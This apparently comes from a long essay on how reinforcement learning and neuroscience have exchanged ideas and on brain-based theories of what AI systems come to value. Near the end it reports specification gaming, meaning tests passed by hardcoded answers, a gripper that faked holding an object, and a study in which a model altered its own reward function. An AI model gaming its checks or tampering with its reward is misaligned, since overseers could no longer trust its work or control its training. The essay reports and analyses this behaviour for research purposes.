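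Experts in both fields also reviewed the ideas. TD learning appeared in machine-learning and psychology journals before neuroscientists applied it to dopamine. The distributional algorithm appeared at machine-learning conferences, where reviewers could check the Atari scores, and the mouse results appeared in *Nature*, where neuroscientists could check the recordings. Reviewers missed some errors, including the 1997 model's mistaken prediction of a dip in dopamine activity after an early reward. But publication in neuroscience journals brought the claims to experimenters who had the equipment to test them, and many did.

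These four conditions come from two successes, so they cannot show what makes an exchange succeed. Many well-funded projects that joined two fields must have failed, and people seldom write histories of them. Klopf's theory had a patient funder and capable mathematicians, but it is still unconfirmed after fifty years. At most, the conditions explain how the claims about dopamine were tested so thoroughly.

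### Who pays now

*NeuroAI*, a 2024 essay in The Transmitter, says that almost nobody used the name NeuroAI until about five years earlier, and that the field now has a growing number of workshops, conferences and academic programs. The BRAIN Initiative, a U.S. government neuroscience program, sponsored one of the workshops.

The largest new university centers have much more money than Barto's group had. In 2021 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropic organization, pledged Harvard $500 million over 15 years for the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together. In 2023 the National Science Foundation awarded $20 million for a similar institute led by Columbia University. Dayan now directs a department at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, which is mostly publicly funded.

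Company support is less secure than support from a charitable foundation with a fixed purpose, which does not have to choose between research and products. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and the combined group's chief product is now Gemini, a family of commercial models. The group's researchers can still study the brain, but they have to compete for time and computing power with products that earn money.

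The U.S. National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), the proceedings of a workshop on the two fields. The works it cites include the 1996 dopamine paper and Sutton's "bitter lesson", along with trials of mental-health chatbots and of software that detects diabetic eye disease. None of them is a theory of how AI systems acquire values.

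The main institutional support for brain-based theories of AI values comes from the Astera Institute, a nonprofit in California founded by Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency. Steven Byrnes, who develops such theories there, publishes most of his work on LessWrong, a discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety research.

### How work on AI values compares

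Astera funds Byrnes's work on AI values and lets him spend years on a theory of the brain that may never lead to a product, much as the Air Force let Barto and Sutton explore Klopf's idea. But this support is fragile because it depends on one donor funding a few people, whereas Montague and Dayan had several sources of money.

The mathematics is only partly shared. Researchers who write about AI values use exactly defined terms from reinforcement learning, such as actor, critic and reward, but the claims that matter most for values are usually not defined exactly. Herd proposes that a person's critic responds to the idea of freedom, but gives no equation for how large the response should be or when it should fail to occur. An experimenter therefore could not use the proposal to predict a cell's firing, whereas Montague and Dayan could do so with the TD error.

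Forum posts on brain-based theories of AI values mostly go without peer review, though forums have some advantages. A paper that was rejected seven times before a journal accepted it could have been online in an afternoon, and in the exchange about heroin, Herd's reader raised a serious objection and Herd gave a serious answer in public. However, forum readers choose what to comment on, and a neuroscientist who thinks a post is wrong has little reason to spend a week explaining why. An author can also leave an objection unanswered, which an editor would not normally allow. The seven rejections show that a good idea can fail peer review, so the lack of it does not count against a theory, but it does mean that fewer people with the relevant expertise have looked for mistakes.

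Existing data are the hardest to supply. For a theory of AI values, the equivalent of Uchida's recordings would be records of what AI systems with known training rewards pursued in situations unlike their training. AI companies have some such records for language models, but Byrnes's theory is mainly about brain-like systems that nobody has built yet.

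## Which way the ideas travelled, and which cases get cited

In most of the exchanges described so far, computer scientists worked out the method, and researchers who study animals and brains gained a theory from it. Yet people who argue that AI needs neuroscience often cite reinforcement learning as a past success.

| Exchange | Where the idea arose | Where it went | What the receiving field gained |
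|---|---|---|---|
| TD learning | Computer science, partly from work on animal conditioning | The rest of AI, and back to psychology by 1990 | AI: a way to learn from delayed reward. Psychology: a model of conditioning that covers timing and second-order conditioning |
| Dopamine as an error signal | Computer science (the TD error) | Neuroscience, in the 1990s | An explanation of recordings that Schultz already had, and predictions for new experiments |
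| Two-step task | Psychology (habits and goals) and computer science (model-free and model-based learning) | Neuroscience in 2011, then AI in 2016 | Neuroscience: a disputed measure of planning. AI: a test for its networks, but no new method |
| Meta-reinforcement learning | AI in 2016, with an older parallel in Harlow's monkeys | Neuroscience, in 2018 | A theory of what dopamine teaches the prefrontal cortex |
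| Distributional reinforcement learning | AI in 2017 | Neuroscience, in 2020 | A possible reason why dopamine cells differ from one another |

AI gained a new method only from TD learning, and researchers disagree about how much of that method came from animals.

### How much TD learning owes to animal research

Samuel Gershman, a co-author of the 2011 study that introduced the two-step task, takes up this question in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* He notes that Sutton and Barto relied on largely the same experiments in their 1981 article on conditioning and their 1990 chapter, but only the 1990 model used TD learning. If the experiments had been a powerful source of inspiration, Gershman argues, Sutton and Barto should have found the TD rule in 1981.

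In between, they came to understand the engineering problem better. By the end of the 1980s they had a clear account of what a learner should predict, the sum of future rewards, and a rule that followed from it. They then returned to animal learning with a better model. The dopamine findings played no part, because nobody connected them with TD learning until the 1990s.

Hassabis, Kumaran and two colleagues, all of whom worked at DeepMind, give a different account in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They call the development of TD learning "inextricably intertwined" with conditioning research, and they stress second-order conditioning, as in the dog's response to the click.

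Gershman's comparison shows that the conditioning data were not enough to produce TD learning, but it doesn't show that Sutton and Barto could have developed it without them. Second-order conditioning, which the Rescorla–Wagner rule got wrong, gave them a reason to look for a better rule, though the solution seems to have come from engineering. Samuel's checkers program used a similar rule in the 1950s without drawing on animal research, so conditioning research wasn't the only way to get there.

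Part of the disagreement is about what "neuroscience" means. Hassabis and colleagues use the word in the "widest possible sense", which includes psychology and the study of behavior, so they can count TD learning as a case of neuroscience helping AI. But many readers will take the word to mean the study of neurons, and Gershman thinks biology in that sense played very little role. Klopf's guess about neurons did bring Barto and Sutton together, but they ended up with a different rule from his.

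Gershman also has a more general reason to doubt that engineers can discover algorithms by studying the brain. Measurements of neurons do not by themselves reveal the principle behind them, so researchers have to know what kind of structure they are looking for, and they have usually learned that from elsewhere. Neuroscientists based their theories of efficient coding on information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication systems, and they drew models of memory from statistical mechanics. Schultz's dopamine recordings fit this pattern, since years passed before a theory explained them.

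### Stronger examples for neuroscience

The case for neuroscience looks stronger outside the study of reward. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, call neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI, and convolutional networks are probably their best example. These neural networks for images slide small detectors, each covering a few pixels, across the whole picture and pass the results to further layers that respond to larger patterns.

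The idea behind convolutional networks goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who reported in 1959 that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to light in one small region of the retina. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network based on their work, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained the first practical version to read handwritten digits. DeepMind's Atari program used a convolutional network.

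Gershman accepts that studies of the visual system inspired convolutional networks, but he points out that their central assumption contradicts Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 data. The networks apply exact copies of a detector everywhere in the image, but the cells in that study differed in the shape and size of the regions they covered. Some responded to a long narrow strip with wide flanks and others to a large area with thin flanks, and the regions ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field.

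Using identical copies of a detector at every position is biologically inaccurate, but it reduces the number of weights a network has to learn. A detector that covers 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights. A network that learned a separate detector for each of 1,000 positions would need 25,000 weights, while one that used identical copies would need only 25. Neuroscience gave AI the valuable idea of layers of small local detectors, and engineers then improved it by ignoring some of the biology.

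Convolutional networks took decades to dominate computer vision. Zador and Escola's group suggest that the delay might reflect the distance between neuroscience and AI, and they want to train more people in both. Gershman mentions advances in computing power and larger data sets. If the lack of these held the networks back, closer cooperation between the fields would not have helped much.

Advocates also cite experience replay, the method by which DeepMind's Atari program learned from stored moments of play. Mnih and colleagues call it "biologically inspired" in their 2015 article on the program, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Hassabis and colleagues make the stronger claim that theories of how the brain's memory systems interact "directly inspired" the method. In one such theory, the hippocampus stores each experience quickly and then replays it during rest and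 sleep, so that the cortex can learn from it slowly.

But experience replay is older than the version of the theory that they cite, which dates from 1995. Lin named the method in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992). Lin's simulated creatures had to find food and avoid enemies, and they learned slowly with the standard methods, which used each experience once and then discarded it. Lin called this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as injuries, are harmful. So Lin had the creatures store recent experiences and learn from them repeatedly. Lin cites Sutton, Watkins and other computer scientists, but no research on the hippocampus.

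Mnih and colleagues cite Lin's later work alongside two papers about the brain. Kumaran and Hassabis had both studied memory in the brain, and it is quite possible that this is why DeepMind chose replay. If so, neuroscience helped engineers choose a method that another engineer had already invented, which is a real contribution but a smaller one than "directly inspired" suggests. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that the program did far worse without replay. This shows that replay matters to the program's performance, but it doesn't show where the idea came from.

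Computing also influenced the brain theory. According to Hassabis and colleagues, its proponents wanted to solve a problem with artificial neural networks, which tend to forget an old task when they learn a new one. Later, an idea from AI helped explain replay. Jensen describes a 2018 theory in which the hippocampus works like Sutton's program Dyna. In several navigation tasks, the replay recorded in rodents matched what would be best for such a program. Because ideas moved in both directions, it makes little sense to credit replay to one field.

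Hassabis and colleagues also describe elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 algorithm that helps a neural network learn a new task without forgetting earlier ones. It slows down changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier tasks. DeepMind's researchers drew on experiments in mice. In those experiments, some of the connections that grew as the mice learned a skill stayed enlarged for months, and the mice forgot the skill if experimenters shrank those connections. This may be the clearest recent case of a finding about neurons leading to an algorithm.

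It hasn't solved the problem, however. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a National Science Foundation workshop, still lists limited learning as one of three basic gaps in current AI, because most systems stop learning once their training ends. The other two are poor handling of the physical world and heavy use of energy and data.

Advocates have also become bolder in their claims about the history of attention. In 2022 Zador and his co-authors wrote that attention in the brain had "loosely inspired" attention in neural networks. The 2026 report, which shares three authors with the earlier paper, lists attention among major advances and describes each as "a specific computational insight extracted from a specific neuroscience finding".

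The earlier wording is more accurate for the transformer. The 2026 report traces attention to the principle that the brain must use its limited processing on the inputs that matter. A standard transformer compares each word with every earlier word before weighting them, so picking out the relevant ones saves no computation, and the amount needed grows quickly with the length of the text.

### Whether a match with the brain validates an algorithm

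Hassabis and colleagues think neuroscience can also help AI by providing evidence for algorithms that engineers already have. If the brain turns out to use a known algorithm, they write, this is "strong support for its plausibility as an integral component" of a generally intelligent system. They therefore think engineers should put more effort into an algorithm that performs worse than expected if neuroscientists find that it is central to how the brain works.

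This claim is more careful than that of Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, who justify the word "validates" by calling the brain "the most intelligent entity we're aware of". The recordings came from mice, so their argument assumes that the finding also holds in people.

Gershman proposes a weaker idea, which he calls convergence. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists later find evidence for it in the brain, that is "a pretty good clue" that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. He adds that a match with the brain is neither necessary nor sufficient for an algorithm to be good. It helps most when existing tests of AI systems cannot distinguish between candidate algorithms.

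By that standard, the mouse result added little, because Atari scores had already distinguished the candidate algorithms. Engineers would learn more from such a result if two algorithms scored equally well and only one matched brain data.

How far a match should raise anyone's confidence depends on how often the brain also seems to match algorithms that lead nowhere. The following numbers are invented. Suppose engineers give a new method an even chance of lasting. If neuroscientists find a counterpart in the brain for 40% of the methods that last and 20% of those that don't, then a match raises the chance to

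$\dfrac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.67$

If they find a counterpart for 30% of the methods that don't last, the chance rises only to 0.57. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the second case is more likely when the match is loose, because a loose match is easy to find for bad methods as well as good ones.

Engineers have gained little from copying some well-established features of the brain. Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and researchers have spent decades on artificial networks that do the same, but leading AI systems do not use spikes. Hassabis and colleagues want to borrow the brain's algorithms and the way it represents information, and they regard spikes as a detail of the hardware. This approach is reasonable, but it requires knowing in advance which features of the brain are details, and Gershman doubts that anyone can tell without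 already having a theory of the computation.

A method can also succeed in AI without an established counterpart in the brain. Developers train nearly all neural networks by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, but neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything similar.

### The programs that rarely get mentioned

Arguments for brain-inspired AI usually rest on the same few examples: early neural networks, convolutional networks, reinforcement learning, attention and sometimes replay. Many other people have tried to build better AI from an understanding of the brain, some with plenty of money and talent.

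Jeff Hawkins, known for the PalmPilot, argued in a 2004 book that a theory of the neocortex would lead to truly intelligent machines, and in 2005 he co-founded Numenta to develop one. The company's main product in those years was hierarchical temporal memory, a method that learns sequences using simplified versions of cortical cells and layers. It found some use in detecting unusual patterns in data streams, such as server readings, but it did not lead to the general intelligence Hawkins wanted, and mainstream AI developed without it. Numenta later worked on making ordinary neural networks run more efficiently. Hawkins co-wrote the 2022 paper that calls neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI.

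Vicarious, a company that a Numenta co-founder helped start in 2010, also hoped to reach general intelligence by following principles from the brain. In 2017 its researchers published a vision system that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, after far less training than a standard network needed. This was a good result on a narrow problem. Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought Vicarious in 2022.

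Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons in hardware. In 2014 IBM presented one with a million artificial neurons that used less than a tenth of a watt, and Intel followed with its own in 2017. Their designers mostly wanted to save energy, and for some tasks they succeeded. They also hoped the chips would be widely used for AI, but that hasn't happened. According to the 2026 workshop report, nearly all of the industry's investment goes to transformers running on conventional graphics processors.

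The largest effort was the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. Its early leaders wanted to simulate a whole human brain and use what they learned to develop new kinds of computing. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing the project, which was later reorganized around shared tools. It produced detailed brain atlases and some neuromorphic machines, but no simulated human brain. The project is only partly relevant as a test of brain-inspired AI, since much of its work was on neuroscience and medicine.

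Hassabis and colleagues explicitly distinguish their approach from neuromorphic computing and from the Blue Brain Project, the forerunner of the Human Brain Project, because both copy the brain's circuits too closely. So they can fairly disclaim both. Numenta and Vicarious are harder to exclude on those grounds, because both companies were looking for the brain's algorithms.

These verdicts could still change. In 1995 convolutional networks would have looked like a minor tool for reading checks, and neural networks in general were out of fashion. Zador and Fellous's group say their program will be needed "whether the current paradigm plateaus in three years or in fifteen". They may be right, but with a time frame that loose, it would take a very long time to conclude that the program had failed.

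### Successes without a denominator

To judge how well brain-inspired AI works, we need to know how many attempts there were, as well as how many succeeded. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that one brain-inspired program changed mainstream AI. The success rate would be 20% if there were 5 brain-inspired programs in total, and 2% if there were 50. Someone who read an article describing only the successful program could not tell which was true.

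The difference matters to anyone funding the next program. If each program costs $10 million, a success costs $50 million on average at a 20% success rate and $500 million at 2%. Even at 2%, the research might be a good investment, because convolutional networks have been worth far more than $500 million and ideas from other sources mostly fail too. If only 1% of those ideas succeed, the brain is still the better place to look. So a funder would also need to know the success rate for other ideas.

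Of convolutional networks and the four efforts by Numenta, Vicarious, the chip designers and the Human Brain Project, one in five succeeded. This is not an estimate of a general success rate, because all five are famous and small projects that ended quietly are much harder to find.

There seems to be no systematic count of brain-inspired AI programs and their results. The closest thing is a count that measures AI's influence on neuroscience instead. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, searched 855,691 neuroscience papers published between 1970 and 2020 for terms connected with AI and found them in the titles or abstracts of 26,374, about 3%. The overlap was especially strong in research on neurodegenerative diseases, and AI tools developed in one part of neuroscience seldom spread to others. An earlier study,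 *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023), used citations to trace which disciplines shape AI research within neuroscience.

These studies show how far neuroscientists have adopted AI, but not how often an idea from the brain improved AI. Fontaine's data would also be a poor place to look for failures, because they include only papers with at least ten citations and so leave out proposals that everyone ignored. They also leave out papers that appeared only at conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their work.

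One way to reduce this bias is to use a list written before the results were in. Hassabis and colleagues wrote one in 2017, although they didn't mean it as a test. They described four areas in which neuroscience was guiding AI research at the time: attention, episodic memory (memory of particular events), working memory and continual learning.

"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence", a 2017 review, describes AI research influenced by neuroscience in attention, episodic memory, working memory and continual learning. Nine years later, attention is central to language models, though its link to the brain is loose. Experience replay, the review's main example from episodic memory, remains common in reinforcement learning. Its chief examples in the other two areas, a network with a separate memory store and elastic weight consolidation, have not become standard parts of leading systems.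 That is a respectable record, but the cases were chosen because their early results were good, so the record for all the brain-inspired ideas of 2017 is probably worse.

The same problem affects the second step of the argument from precedent, which says that the dopamine discovery was not a coincidence because researchers later found two more algorithms in the brain. Three matches would be impressive if researchers had looked for four algorithms, but much less so if they had looked for thirty. Nobody has counted those searches either, and a failed search is hard to publish because it shows only that a certain algorithm did not fit certain cells, and a reviewer could always say that the experimenters had looked in the wrong place.

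Any forecast that the next theory to cross between the two fields will do as well as temporal-difference learning depends on that count. The claim that many dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors has separate support, because many laboratories have tested it directly.

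## Theories that derive AI values from reward learning in the brain, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, a few AI safety researchers have used accounts of reward learning in the brain to predict what AI systems will care about. The two most developed theories are shard theory, by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, and Steven Byrnes's theory of brain-like AI. All three researchers start from humans, the only generally intelligent beings known to acquire human values. In a 2023 interview with Pope on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the host described shard theory as a perspective focused on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

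Both theories mix claims that dopamine research can support with claims about evolution, the cortex and machines, which need other evidence.

### Shard theory

Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Shard Theory*, a series of online posts, make three assumptions about the brain:

1. The cortex starts out with roughly random connections, so a newborn has no built-in idea of juice, friends or death.
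2. The brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, and in this way builds a model of the world.
3. The brain also learns from reward. Genes build simple circuits that detect things like sugar on the tongue, and the reward from these circuits strengthens whatever thoughts led to it.

Pope and Turner describe a baby who waves an arm near a pouch of juice and happens to get some into its mouth. The sugar triggers reward, which strengthens what the baby's brain was doing just before, such as reaching when a pouch is in view. The baby then reaches for pouches more often. As its model of the world improves, it can also turn around to get a pouch it knows is behind it. Pope and Turner call this learned tendency a *shard*, an influence on decisions that activates in situations like those where it earned reward.

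An older child has many shards, which can favor different plans. At a party, a juice shard might push the child toward the kitchen and a friendship shard toward staying in the garden, so the child fetches the juice and brings it back outside. In shard theory, a person's values are the whole collection of such influences. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley center where Turner was working, explains how a friendship shard might form. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

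Dopamine research bears only on the third assumption. The closest support is probably the 2018 experiment that used dopamine to make chosen patterns of activity in mouse brains more frequent, since a thought is presumably a pattern of this kind. But dopamine neurons mostly signal prediction errors, so juice that the baby fully expects should strengthen thoughts very little.

The third assumption also depends on how the brain works out which thoughts led to the reward. Suppose the baby heard its mother's voice, saw the pouch and felt the straps of its high chair just before the juice arrived. The baby could come to care about any of these, depending on how its brain divides the credit among them. A theory of human values needs an account of this division, but researchers have not settled whether TD learning or Jeong and colleagues' model describes it correctly even in thirsty mice.

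Shard theory predicts that an AI system trained by reward will acquire several values, each tied to the kind of situation in which it earned reward. Most of these values would concern things that tended to accompany reward, such as reaching a goal. Some proponents conclude that developers would not have to give a system exactly the right values, because even a few human-friendly ones would influence its decisions.

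In 2023, Turner and several colleagues looked for such values in a network that other researchers had trained to steer a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how close it was to each. They found parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the mouse by changing the activity of those parts. This fits the idea of several values that depend on the situation. But one could also have predicted without shard theory that the network would confuse the cheese with the corner, because the two went together in training.

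One reader of the original shard theory posts thought that nearly all their true claims had appeared before under other names, especially in research on prediction in the brain. Another asked for a definition of a shard precise enough to test, including how many neurons make up a shard and whether the number changes. Without such a definition, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory. Others objected that political attitudes are partly heritable, although shard theorists hold that genes cannot build in concepts like "democrat".

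Another reader compared shard theory to training AI systems on human feedback, which has well-known failures, such as a robot gripper that moved in front of the camera so that it only seemed to be holding an object. A defender replied that if shard theory is true, this kind of learning is the only process known to have produced human values, so critics have to explain why it would work in people and fail in AI. One possible reason is that evolution shaped people's innate rewards over millions of years.

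*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024), a post that asks whether shard theory is true of humans, compares the theory with research on learning in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make what people learn less dependent on context. For example, someone who becomes a vegetarian after reading a book changes what she orders in every restaurant at once, without learning from reward in each one.

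### "Reward is not the optimization target"

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that defining reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward, as Sutton and Barto's textbook does, doesn't imply that a clever enough system will want reward for its own sake. He thinks many people draw that conclusion from such definitions. He calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer whose task is to eat pizza would rather have the reward than the pizza.

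When you go out for pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as "It'll be fun to see my friends" and "The pizza shop is nearby". If none of those thoughts was about reward, you don't become more interested in reward. But if you went because you expected the pizza to activate your reward circuits, that thought also grows stronger, and with enough repetition you might come to care mainly about reward.

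Turner's argument is mainly about policy gradient methods, which adjust a network in proportion to reward minus a baseline. Suppose a person presses a button to give a robot a reward of 1 when it puts trash in a bin, and the baseline is 0.4. The difference, 0.6, scales the update that makes the robot more likely to repeat the action in similar situations. If the reward had been 0, the difference of −0.4 would have made the action less likely. Reward enters the calculation only as a multiplier, so the robot can improve without representing reward.

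Turner doesn't expect the robot to seize the button if it later discovers what the button does. Its training has strengthened thoughts about trash, and pressing the button repeatedly would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor. He thinks people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason. Shard theorists explain why people avoid heroin differently from Herd, who thought that the critic predicts withdrawal. They say that a person's existing shards steer her away from heroin because she can foresee that it would create a new shard that works against them.

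Some defenders of the standard view cite theorems showing that certain algorithms always find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume the learner tries every action. A real system that did so would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, you would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take cocaine, provided the reward was large enough.

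He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward optimizers because it selects for high reward. If a system earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting high reward. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few people care about that for its own sake.

The main objection is that Turner's argument covers only some algorithms. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that model-free methods are what programmers fall back on when they can't do anything smarter, and that programs that plan ahead, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, do aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* asked for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms aim at reward. In 2023 Turner added a note saying that his essay is about model-free policy gradients. He expects similar conclusions for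 many model-based systems, depending on how much of their computation is planning.

This limit matters because people probably plan at least some of the time, so the argument may not apply to the brains that inspired shard theory. The argument also fits poorly with the networks that Wang and colleagues trained. Their training was model-free, but unlike the robot, they received information about reward from the start.

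Turner has also withdrawn his 2022 argument that a system early in training would have no more reason to think "putting trash away leads to reward" than "putting trash away leads to a blue wall". Language models learn about reward from text before any training by reward begins, and he now grants that training by reward may strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there.

In a later defense of the essay, Turner distinguishes wanting reward from *specification gaming*, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected answers into its code to pass a test. Turner says that frontier models often game specifications, but that this does not show they want the reward itself.

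As evidence, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude on increasingly serious kinds of reward gaming to see whether it would go on to alter its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Anthropic's researchers were more concerned that it happened at all, since they had never trained the model to do it. The result supports Turner's claim that such behavior is rare, but a system that wanted reward could also pursue it without tampering.

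Turner has said what would prove him wrong. He predicts that nobody will show a system that, after ordinary training by reward, does both of the following:

- It chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself.

He also predicts that if someone finds such a system, it will have learned the behavior from text about misbehaving AI and not from reinforcement learning alone. This claim is easier to check than most in this area, but the second condition makes it harder to prove him wrong, because a system that always preferred reward and never tampered with the signal would not count. He acknowledges that nobody knows how to test reliably why an AI system chose an action.

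### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus and striatum. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows evolved rules encoded in the genome. Some of these rules control the body directly, for example by causing goosebumps in the cold. Others trigger reward signals to the learning subsystem, such as when an underfed animal finds food.

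| Step in Byrnes's argument | Support from dopamine research |
|---|---|
| Most of the brain learns from scratch | None; the evidence comes from elsewhere, and researchers dispute it |
| The hypothalamus and brainstem determine what is rewarding | Little; the recordings show errors about reward, not what makes juice rewarding |
| Circuits through the striatum learn to predict reward and many other signals | Strong for reward, suggestive for the other signals |
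| People think of a plan and keep it if its predicted value is high | Some, though results from the two-step task are ambiguous |
| Kindness and a sense of justice grow out of innate social rewards | None |
| The values of an AI system built this way will depend heavily on its reward function | None; this is a forecast about machines |

Byrnes argues that the brain needs both subsystems because the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent a learned idea. Mice run away from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The visual cortex may learn to recognize birds, but which neurons do so depends on the mouse's experience, so evolution could not have wired those neurons to the escape reflex. The brainstem instead has its own simple visual system, which works from birth.

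Byrnes also has to explain how abstract ideas, such as paying off a loan, could feel good when the hypothalamus has no concept of debt. He proposes a large set of predictors that learn which thoughts tend to come before which bodily signals. Suppose you are cold and think of a sweater upstairs. You get no warmer during the thirty-second climb, but a predictor has learned that this thought usually leads to comfort. The brainstem uses the prediction for the time being, so you keep climbing. When you put the sweater on, the real signal arrives and corrects the prediction if necessary.

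This is close to TD learning, which works poorly over long delays. If each step lasts 0.3 seconds, a month contains nearly ten million steps, and a simple TD learner passes credit back only one step per attempt. People learn to plan vacations in far fewer attempts. Byrnes proposes that the thought "I'm going on vacation" is active both when you book the trip and when you reach the beach, so the brain can connect the two at once. Explanations of why the dopamine burst jumps from reward to cue use long-lasting traces in the same way.

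Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, including some for pain, tears and goosebumps. Dopamine neurons differ from one another, as his theory requires, but a theory with so many signals can fit almost any recording. A reader of one of his earlier posts on dopamine objected that the model ruled out nothing that existing observations had not already ruled out. Byrnes has since said that nearly everything he wrote about anatomy in one of those posts was at least partly wrong. He stands by its more general points, including that learning from scratch is a useful idea and that a brain may benefit from more than one reward signal.

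### Where Byrnes and the shard theorists disagree

Byrnes agrees with Turner that a trained system does not necessarily pursue reward. He points out that people avoid addictive drugs they have never tried, and that some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Like Herd, he attributes these choices to the critic.

The theories differ over what the innate circuits can detect. Some shard theorists think these circuits respond to simple signals such as sugar and can't detect a person's thoughts. In Byrnes's theory, the predictors send the brainstem signals about every thought, so it can reward or punish an idea before anyone acts on it. For example, imagining a friend in pain could feel bad immediately. If Byrnes is right, evolution had a way to shape what people care about in some detail. Otherwise, human values depend more on which experiences happened to come with simple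 rewards.

Byrnes also disagrees with Pope and Turner about upbringing. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a 2026 post about his latest revisions, he advises developers of brain-like AI to "mostly forget about the childhood environment". He expects such a system to keep learning after its release and to settle into whatever suits its reward function in the real world, much as adults living far from their parents often drop the habits they were raised with. Pope and Turner give early experience a larger role because they think a capable agent will try to protect its established values from later change. Both views may be partly right about people, since some adults keep their parents' religion and others don't. Neither theory predicts the size of each effect.

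### Brain-like systems and language models

In Byrnes's theory, social instincts such as sympathy and guilt come from particular circuits in the steering subsystem. Some very capable people seem to lack them, so he concludes that intelligence doesn't require these instincts. A programmer could give a brain-like system a reward for increasing a company's bank balance, and it might become highly intelligent without caring about people. He therefore expects that brain-like systems will have "radically non-human" motivations unless developers learn how to prevent this.

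Byrnes gives several reasons for tracing even the wish for justice to innate rewards. One is that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, will never develop any goals if programmers always set its reward to 0. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, and others that control aggression. The MuZero argument shows that a learner needs some source of reward, but not that people have innate rewards for social behavior. The rodent cells are better evidence, although caring for pups is very different from wanting a fair trial for a stranger.

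The claim that the cortex learns from scratch has prominent opponents. Byrnes lists the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the mind contains many specialized abilities shaped by evolution, and Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computational models of thought. He also mentions people who say that evolution "pretrained" the cortex. Byrnes thinks these opponents are mistaken, though he calls himself enthusiastic about evolutionary psychology. If the opponents are right, some of what makes people kind may be built into the cortex, and developers who copied only the brain's rewards would miss it.

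When a reader asked which AI systems the theory covers, Byrnes said the most important test is whether a system is an actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learner. Some of his analysis is probably relevant to systems that meet this test, though he made no promises, because the description fits "a thousand different models". The analysis probably doesn't apply to other systems. He treats language models as off-topic because he thinks they get most of their abilities by imitating human text, a process with no counterpart in the brain.

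This limit makes Byrnes's theory more credible but less useful for now, since most current concern is about language models. It also suggests a test that could be run now on small actor-critic, model-based programs, whose reward functions researchers know exactly. Byrnes or one of his critics could predict what such a program would pursue in an unfamiliar environment, then check.

### Finding out what the brain rewards

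If Byrnes is right that kindness depends on innate rewards, researchers could try to find those rewards and copy them. Adam Marblestone had a similar idea before he encountered Byrnes's work. In Asterisk, he recalls proposing in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions into the brain, and that different ones might train different parts of the cortex. A cost function is a quantity that a learner tries to keep low. Marblestone credits Byrnes with showing how this could work across the whole brain.

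*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault, Marblestone and others, proposes research to infer the brain's cost and reward functions from neural and behavioral data. The proposal depends less on dopamine research than it might seem, because researchers have to study the circuits that carry reward information to dopamine neurons to learn why an outcome was rewarding.

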